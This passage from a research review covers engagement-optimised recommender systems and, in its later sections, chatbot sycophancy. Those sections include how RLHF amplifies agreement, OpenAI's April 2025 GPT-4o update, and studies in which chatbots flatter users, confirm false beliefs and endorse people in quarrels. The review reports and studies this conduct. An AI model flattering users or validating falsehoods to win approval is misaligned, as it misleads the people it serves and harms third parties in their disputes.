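The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results. The model implies that without self-control problems people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a reduction of 31%. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because the model includes habit, so giving in today strengthens the temptation tomorrow. The figure depends on simplifying assumptions, for instance about how fast habits fade, though most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave larger effects. It also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, reports that self-control problems add under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

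This is some of the best evidence for the two-preference model of the party guest and the crisps. The average participant would have chosen in advance to spend about a third of her recorded engagement time on something else. However, the harm per minute seems low. The 2026 summary estimates the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or less than 30 cents per excess hour. Across American social media users, that comes to $20.3 billion a year, while estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

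The survey results were modest too. Subjective well-being rose by 0.09 SD in the group paid to cut back and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD in the group with limits. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

So a platform can be good for its users overall even though a third of their time on it is excessive. But a product team choosing between two versions of a feed can't assume that the one people use longer is better for them, since the extra minutes could come largely from weaker self-control. Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether users would want a feature if they chose in advance, and they call for more research on how to tell addictive features from enjoyable ones. Courts now face a similar problem, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and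 Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The experiments so far tested whole platforms, which combine a ranking system with friends, news and much else. Milli and colleagues studied the ranking separately. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each user. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

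The comparison with the chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts may want an angry feed. The audit measured how much anger the ranking added beyond what the chronological feed would have shown.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
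| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or to her own side, in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt anxious | +0.12 |
| Reader felt sad | +0.09 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of her political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranked feed made readers feel more of every emotion the researchers asked about. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought a company would want people to enjoy themselves and return. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking clearly increased the time people spent on the platform, but readers wanted the ranked tweets only very slightly more than the chronological ones overall. Engagement was an especially poor guide for political content, since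 readers wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

Stated preferences also have problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each reader said she wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Critics who dislike engagement ranking because it divides people may dislike this result almost as much.

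The audit captured only one moment, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The ranking also had some influence on the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and writers learn which kinds of post do well. The audit may therefore have understated how much ranking changes what people see.

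### Political attitudes

Angrier feeds could also harm people who never use them, by making a whole society more hostile, but the evidence for this is weaker. As part of the same 2020 project with Meta, Andrew Guess and co-authors replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party over the following three months. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources did not detectably change political attitudes either.

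These null results are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of a different feed makes people noticeably more or less hostile. They provide little evidence about mood or life satisfaction, which the experiments were not designed to measure. The results may also depend on which feed people started with and which one they were switched to.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used the platform more and shifted towards conservative opinions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and immigration. People who moved the other way hardly changed.

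The explanation seems to be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the researchers switched the ranking off. If a feed has lasting effects like this, switching it off for people who have used it for years may show no change even though it once affected them. Meta's experiments only switched ranking off, so they could have missed such an effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party people identified with, and the X experiment does not show whether a shift in opinion makes anyone better or worse off.

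### Where personalised ranking helps

The evidence is more favourable for recommender systems in shops. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) analysed an experiment in which a large online retailer showed some shoppers a personalised ranking of products and others a list based on bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search and buy more. The worry is that the retailer was steering them towards high-margin products.

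To check, the researchers modelled how people search and how the retailer ranks products, then used the model to infer the retailer's goals. The retailer gave some weight to profit in its ranking, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus because it mostly served shoppers' tastes. Morozov and colleagues suggest that retailers may have good reason to rank this way, since satisfied customers come back.

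In this case, higher engagement and higher estimated welfare went together. Purchases are probably a better signal than clicks on a feed, because buying something costs money and so people usually give some thought to whether they want it. The surplus estimate still relies on revealed preference, so it would not account for purchases that people later regretted. It also covers only one retailer, so it shows that personalised ranking can benefit users, but not how often it does.

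### How far the experiments can be trusted

The deactivation studies agree that leaving social media improves mood slightly on average, but the true effect could be smaller or larger than they estimate. Participants knew whether they had left, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The 2020 study had its control group leave for a week, which reduced this risk but didn't remove it. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed that study, and all participants were willing to leave for $25 a week. People who get the most from Facebook would probably have refused, so the average user might gain less from leaving than the participants did.

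There are also reasons to think the effects are larger. Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that the trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks while her friends keep using social media. Critics of social media are mostly concerned with what happened when nearly all teenagers joined and stayed for years. A girl who learned at thirteen to compare herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks off Instagram. And if her classmates still organise their social lives there, quitting may leave her out, which would offset some of the benefit.

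Felton's argument shows that small effects in these trials are compatible with large effects on a generation, but, as Felton acknowledges, it does not show that the large effects exist. Benefits might also fade as people get used to being offline. A better test would randomly assign whole groups, such as schools, to conditions, so that teenagers and their friends would change their habits together.

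These experiments are also somewhat old. The Facebook fieldwork dates from 2018 and 2020, the screen-time study from 2020, and both Twitter studies from 2023. Facebook and Instagram have since reduced the political content in their feeds, and short videos chosen by a ranking system have become far more common. None of the experiments tested a feed made up mainly of such videos. The deactivation and screen-time studies also included only adults.

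## Do recommender systems do better when they aim at something other than engagement?

A recommender system can rank items by anything it can estimate for each of them. Engagement is the usual choice, partly because users generate millions of examples of it a day without anyone asking. For most other targets, someone has to collect evidence from users or from people who rate content, then train a model on it to predict the target for items nobody has rated.

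### Other ways to score a post

Surveys are the most direct alternative. A platform asks randomly chosen users about the post they have just seen, trains a model to predict what each user would say about other posts, and adds the predictions to its ranking formula. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Facebook's short videos. Users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and the system moves videos up or down based on the rating it predicts. When they identified a video as a good match, Meta's older rules were right 48% of the time and the survey model 63%.

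*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used user surveys. At one of them, the correlation between predicted and actual survey answers was only about 0.2.

Platforms can also ask people what they want from a feed as a whole. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed users and built feeds from their answers. When participants chose between pairs of posts, these feeds matched 61% of their choices, while the baseline feed matched 48%, about the rate expected by chance. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own feeds, which differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than a random order did. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking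 Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that scores posts by the values they express, such as humility, and reorders a feed by the weight each user gives to each value. The system can only reorder posts the platform's own ranking has already selected.

Quality scores, such as ratings for clickbait or informativeness, are the same for every viewer. Some come from paid raters, some from models trained on human ratings, and some from fixed rules. Bridging scores are higher for content that people on opposing political sides both value. Suppose 90 left-wing and 2 right-wing users approve of one post, while 40 left-wing and 35 right-wing users approve of another. Counting all approvals ranks the first post higher, by 92 to 75, but counting only each post's approvals from the less favorable side ranks the second higher, by 35 to 2.

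User controls, such as "see less like this", record deliberate requests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these requests agree well with surveys and quality scores, but few people use the controls.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage meaningful interactions between people. He presented the change as good for users' well-being, citing research that linked well-being to contact with friends and family, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

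But a computer cannot detect whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook counted interactions. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that the formula gave one point for a like, five for a reshare and thirty for a substantial comment, adjusted for how close the people involved were. Facebook's own researchers warned that the formula rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments too. Political parties in Europe told the company they had started posting more negative material in response to the formula.

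The new target was therefore several steps away from welfare, because it used comments as a proxy for conversation, conversation as a proxy for closeness, and closeness as a proxy for well-being. The research Zuckerberg cited concerned the link between closeness and well-being, but comments were a poor proxy for conversation, and political parties and publishers seeking reach made them a worse one. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. The leaked documents mostly concern what people posted and what spread, so they don't establish whether the average user ended up better or worse off.

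### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings without needing the platforms' cooperation. A browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X sent to a participant's computer and rearranged them before they appeared. In an experiment that ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Expert judges selected three of the alternatives through a competition, and the researchers chose the other two.

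Two of the rankers only reordered posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" used a language model to rate each one for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and ranked them by their average rating. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" started with the same average, then subtracted half the average rating for manipulative features, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half the average for toxic ones, such as insults and threats. A post rated 0.6 for the good qualities, 0.1 for manipulation and 0.1 for toxicity would score 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.5. A post rated 0.2 for the good qualities, 0.6 for manipulation and 0.8 for toxicity would score −0.5.

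The other three brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans. Diverse Approval replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted average voters of both parties would value. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets on topics the participant already followed.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experiences on the platforms (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
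|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level. Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The experiences index is based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they thought bad for the world. A negative figure on this index means worse experiences.

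Polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points from about 40, although that figure alone is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare it with the long-run American trend, a widening of about 0.6 points a year. The polarisation result would not be significant after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes they planned to test. However, the estimated effect was a reduction for all five rankers, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a similar drop of 2.1 points. The statistical evidence is stronger for the small decline in people's experiences, which comes mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both showed people unfamiliar political material, which may have been unpleasant or have displaced posts they valued.

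The researchers measured well-being with five questions about mood, energy and interest in daily life, and found no change. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.04 to +0.03 SD, which excludes a gain as large as the 0.06 SD from five extra weeks off Facebook in the 2020 deactivation study. But participants had little exposure to the new rankings, because the extension didn't change the feeds on their phones. It worked only on desktop computers, where they spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms.

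A feed that is better in one respect therefore won't necessarily make its users happier. Lower hostility largely benefits other people, such as neighbours who vote differently. The user may gain little from it and may even enjoy the feed less. Someone who counts good relations between citizens as part of a good life might accept that trade on users' behalf, but the participants had not asked for it and did not know which ranking their feed used.

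### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

A job recommender has a clearer purpose than a social feed, so it is easier to say what a good recommendation is. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) compared two systems for recommending vacancies. The French public employment service, which worked with them, had a system that matched vacancies to people's registered preferences and qualifications, and the researchers had built one that learned from past hires. On average, the vacancy ranked first by predicted hiring ranked 2,027th by preference.

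Their welfare criterion is the expected gain to the job seeker from seeing a vacancy. It multiplies the chance that she applies (a), the chance that she gets the job if she applies (h), and how much better off than in continued search the job would make her. Nobody observes the last of these. The model infers it from a, on the reasoning that a job most people like her would apply for probably offers a large gain, while one that few would apply for is usually only just worth having. Under a standard assumption about how tastes vary, the criterion becomes:

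welfare score = h × [−ln(1 − a)]

Three invented vacancies show how the other rankings go wrong:

| Vacancy | Chance she applies | Chance of a hire if she applies | Chance of both | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 0.046 |
| Good fit | 50% | 9% | 4.5% | 0.062 |
| Easy to get | 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 0.053 |

A system that predicts applications would recommend a job seeker's dream job, even though she will almost certainly not get it. One that predicts hires would recommend a job that is easy to get, because it counts a barely acceptable job the same as an excellent one. Clicks are weaker evidence of her interest than applications, since clicking takes almost no effort and may only mean that the title caught her attention.

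In the first experiment, in 2022, 18,947 job seekers each saw ten vacancies. The best combined ranking kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the highest predicted chance of a hire and ordered them by preference. It received the highest ratings, and people clicked on 4.8% of its vacancies, compared with 4.2% when vacancies were ranked by preference alone. The second experiment, in 2023, tested a wider set of systems with 30,973 people. Ranking by predicted applications drew about twice as many applications as ranking by preference. So did a version of the hiring model that added preferences and predicted applications. This expanded model also had the highest estimated welfare score, close to that of the best possible ranking.

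The gap between the proxy and welfare was modest in this setting. People applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, and when applications are that rare, the chance that someone applies and is hired is almost the same as the welfare score. Good predictions of hires therefore served job seekers fairly well. Bied and colleagues expect larger gaps where recommendations have more influence over what people apply for.

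The result still depends on the model. There were too few hires to compare the systems reliably, and every group received recommendations, so the experiments cannot show whether any of the systems helped people find work. The criterion treats applications as evidence of what is good for the applicant, without using later reports of how people liked their jobs. It also does not account for other job seekers, whose chances fall if the system sends many people to the same vacancy.

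### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Some platforms keep the same ranking target and add content meant to benefit users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use this way. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. During the campaign week, users randomly assigned to the campaign used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

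Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning from the campaign that some users liked celebrity content. It had shown these users little of it before, so it had little evidence of their interest. After the campaign, it recommended more. The lasting effect supports this explanation, because the reminders had stopped and any novelty would have worn off. The extra use doesn't prove that people were worse off, since their feeds may have become more interesting, but the campaign failed by its own standard. When a recommender keeps learning from what people watch, a well-meant feature can lead them to watch more, so a test of such a feature has to follow users after the feature ends.

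### What a different target costs the company

Companies that depend on advertising have a reason to resist any target that shortens visits, and abandoning predicted engagement altogether does seem expensive. Besides the losses from the 2020 chronological feeds, Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, in which time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling.

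Adding other signals to engagement reduces usage much less than replacing engagement does, and over long periods it may increase usage. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the rank of tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks. By three months watch time had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. In both cases, a short experiment would have led the company to the wrong conclusion about its own interests.

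Survey-based ranking has a similar record. Meta tested its interest survey on more than 10 million users and reports 5.4% more high ratings, 6.8% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures seem to reflect mainly the two rankers that only reordered posts, since the estimates for those two alone are almost identical. Diverse Approval, by contrast, cut use of X by half a minute. Across the three platforms, the loss was about 2% of desktop time and not clearly distinguishable from zero.

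So companies seem able to move away from pure engagement without always losing money, though most of this evidence is about use and return visits, which are only proxies for revenue. Companies also have more reason to publish the changes that worked for them than the ones they dropped.

The way companies choose survey questions further complicates the answer. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions on a large video platform. Asking people whether they were likely to return for similar posts improved predictions of who came back the next day, but asking whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests did not. The researchers, who work at Meta, built the first question into the ranking. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, while complaints and other negative feedback fell by 1% to 3%. Users probably got a slightly better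 feed, but the company had chosen the question because it predicted return visits, and such a question favours whatever brings people back.

A company may be able to raise both welfare and return visits, for example by removing clickbait, but the two goals conflict when users would be better off visiting less often. Participants in the 2020 screen-time study would on average have chosen to spend about a third less time on their apps, and these commercial results provide no evidence that a platform could help them do that without losing money.

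## Do users' ratings show which chatbots are good for them?

Social media companies mostly add survey answers to a formula based on engagement. Chatbot developers rely more on what people say, because they use people's judgements of replies to train the model as well as to test it. A rating seems to be better evidence of benefit than a minute of use, since the user has at least considered whether the reply was good. But she usually gives it right after reading the reply, before she has followed the advice or found out whether it was sound.

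### How people's choices become a training target

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every reply a score that predicts these choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the most widely used formula:

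chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often, while limiting how far it moves from the original model. In an idealised version of this step, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. A larger β means the developer optimises harder.

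Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. If all replies of the same kind get the same score, agreeing replies score about 0.4 points higher than corrections, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Optimisation strength β | Chatbot agrees with the false belief |
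|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |

The reward model in this example predicts the raters' judgments perfectly, yet training turns their mild bias into a strong habit in the chatbot. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal the problem if most of them share the bias. Shapira and his co-authors prove that training raises sycophancy only when agreeing replies are over-represented among high-scoring replies. If raters had preferred corrections, the same training would have made the chatbot less sycophantic. The effect is also small where the original model is sure of its facts. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 5 would be 7%.

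Raters seem to favour replies that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of human preference data, in which replies that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. But ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

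Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers' choice of training examples may matter more than what users like. Their models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. Developers of commercial chatbots can also train on ratings from their own users, as OpenAI tried in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the 27th the company had decided something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

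OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, such as whether replies are correct, safe, helpful and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

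OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the launch. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In a live test, a small number of users tried the new model, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results over these impressions and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first statement, which admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

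The live test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured users' approval, which part of the model's training had rewarded. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The episode is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and nobody outside the company can separate their effects. It is also weaker evidence of how users fared, because OpenAI judged the update by its own standards of good behaviour and published no measurements of users' welfare.

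### Conversations that people rate highly and may regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings with signs of disempowerment in ordinary use. The researchers, half of them from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

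Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are. The researchers therefore measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these results. It takes three forms:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot may mislead a user about the facts. Letting a mistaken statistic pass is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgements to the chatbot. It is mild if she occasionally asks for its opinion and severe if she trusts nobody else's.
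- Action distortion potential arises when a user leaves personal decisions to the chatbot. Asking whether to send a message now is mild, while handing over decisions in many parts of her life is severe.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the counts are approximate.

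Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

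It is hard to say whether these rates are high, because the researchers had no comparable figures for human advisers. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the study, thought that a human who undermined fewer than ten of every 10,000 people who came for advice would have a good record. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day involving severe reality distortion potential.

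The researchers applied the same classification to over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held within every topic, so it does not arise simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

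Ratings were well below average when the transcript suggested that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. But users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations above average and, like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, saw no reason to complain.

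The high ratings do not show that users preferred to be misled. Only some users leave ratings, and Anthropic thinks they tend to do so when a conversation stands out as very good or very bad. A rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Most of the flagged conversations may have done no harm. Even so, if users disliked this kind of influence, their ratings should have been lower.

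Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. So the model did not share the bias in the raw ratings, but it did not make replies less disempowering either.

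### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Experiments can show how a chatbot's agreement affects people, because the researchers decide who gets it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 American adults. They prompted the same GPT-4o model to act as a sycophantic version, which supported the user's views, and a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two experiments added a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning.

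In the first experiment, people said that when they sought advice, they valued emotional support and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. In the second, the sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one (d = 0.54 and 0.73), but its practical advice seemed no better. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the matter enough.

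The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical support might be harmful.

| Outcome over three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the conversations | Higher |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher, and rising faster |
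| Preference for close friends and family over AI as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |

A company that went by helpfulness ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version, although its users were less satisfied with the people in their lives. The drop was about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. People felt better after individual conversations with the sycophantic version, but their general mood did not differ between the three chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this agrees with other trials of similar length, including a month-long trial of chatbots designed to seek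 a relationship with users.

A fourth group had no chatbot. Its members took only the first and last surveys, so they cannot serve as a comparison for social satisfaction, which the researchers tracked during the three weeks. The article also gives no results comparing any of the chatbots with this group. The trial is therefore evidence that a sycophantic chatbot is worse for social satisfaction than a neutral one, but it does not show whether the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version is better or worse for people than no chatbot.

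In the last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each unlabeled version and chose the one they would most like to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance.

### Advice about a quarrel

When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, only the user rates the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models supported the writer 51% of the time on average.

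They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, which used imagined disputes, endorsement lowered willingness to make repairs by 21% and 28%. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to return to their source.

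These comparisons probably overstate what flattery does on its own. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. Ibrahim and her co-authors used a neutral chatbot in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

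The Cheng experiments also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether people later made up. An apology is not always the right outcome, either. In the imagined disputes, independent readers had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong, but nobody made that judgment for the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. When the user is in the wrong, though, some of the harm from the chatbot's flattery falls on the other person.

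### May people simply prefer agreement?

One could reply that this is the users' business. People choose friends who take their side, and after a bad day many of them want comfort more than criticism. Users in the three-week trial felt better after their conversations and saw other people as much as before. A hedonist could reasonably decide that twelve pleasant conversations were worth a slight drop in social satisfaction. A chatbot that insisted on challenging people who had not asked for it would also replace their judgement with its developer's. Sharma and colleagues recognise this, and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

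This reply is weaker if people who want an impartial opinion mistake flattery for one, because then they have not chosen flattery. The evidence on whether they do is divided. In Ibrahim's last experiment, people who picked the sycophantic version mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were less likely than people who picked the challenging version to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. They seem to have wanted sympathy and known that they were getting it. Cheng's participants, by contrast, often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* reports that they rated the flattering and critical versions equally objective.

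People in Ibrahim's experiment chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, before any effect on their relationships could appear, so even an informed choice would be limited evidence. A better test would explain how the chatbots differ in manner and the likely effects, let people use each for a few weeks, and then ask which they want for future conversations. If most still chose the agreeable one, a desire theorist would have little ground for objecting on their behalf, though a friend with whom a user had quarrelled would still have grounds to object.

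Ratings can also change as people keep using a chatbot, which makes them harder to interpret. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had information about the user. Repeated use changed how useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than this personalisation did. A company that compares ratings from new users of one product with those from regular users of another may be measuring familiarity.

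### What developers use besides ratings

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when live tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to its expert testers and planned optional early testing for users who want to give detailed feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI both train models partly on synthetic examples generated from written principles for model behavior, as Sharma and colleagues describe. Shapira and colleagues propose a more specific remedy, which lowers the scores of agreeing replies just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

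These measures may be working to some extent. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Ibrahim and Cheng deliberately made the chatbots in their experiments agreeable, so the results show how sycophancy affects people but not how much of it users of the latest models encounter.

Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems or code, so that the reward does not depend on human approval. This does not guarantee a less agreeable chatbot. OLMo 3, an open model that Yang and colleagues studied, went through a final stage of this training after its preference training, and its rate of siding with the user's stated opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

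## Do chatbots change people's well-being over weeks of use?

People often feel better right after talking to a chatbot, which is also when developers usually ask for a rating. To find out whether the improvement lasts, researchers have to follow people for longer and compare them with a group that did something else. The meaning of the result depends on what that group did. Suppose Maria would feel the same after a month with a warm, chatty assistant as after a month with a curt one. Both assistants might help her, or neither might, and only a comparison with a month of no chatbot could show which. Several of the large trials compared chatbots only with other chatbots.

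### Relief after a conversation

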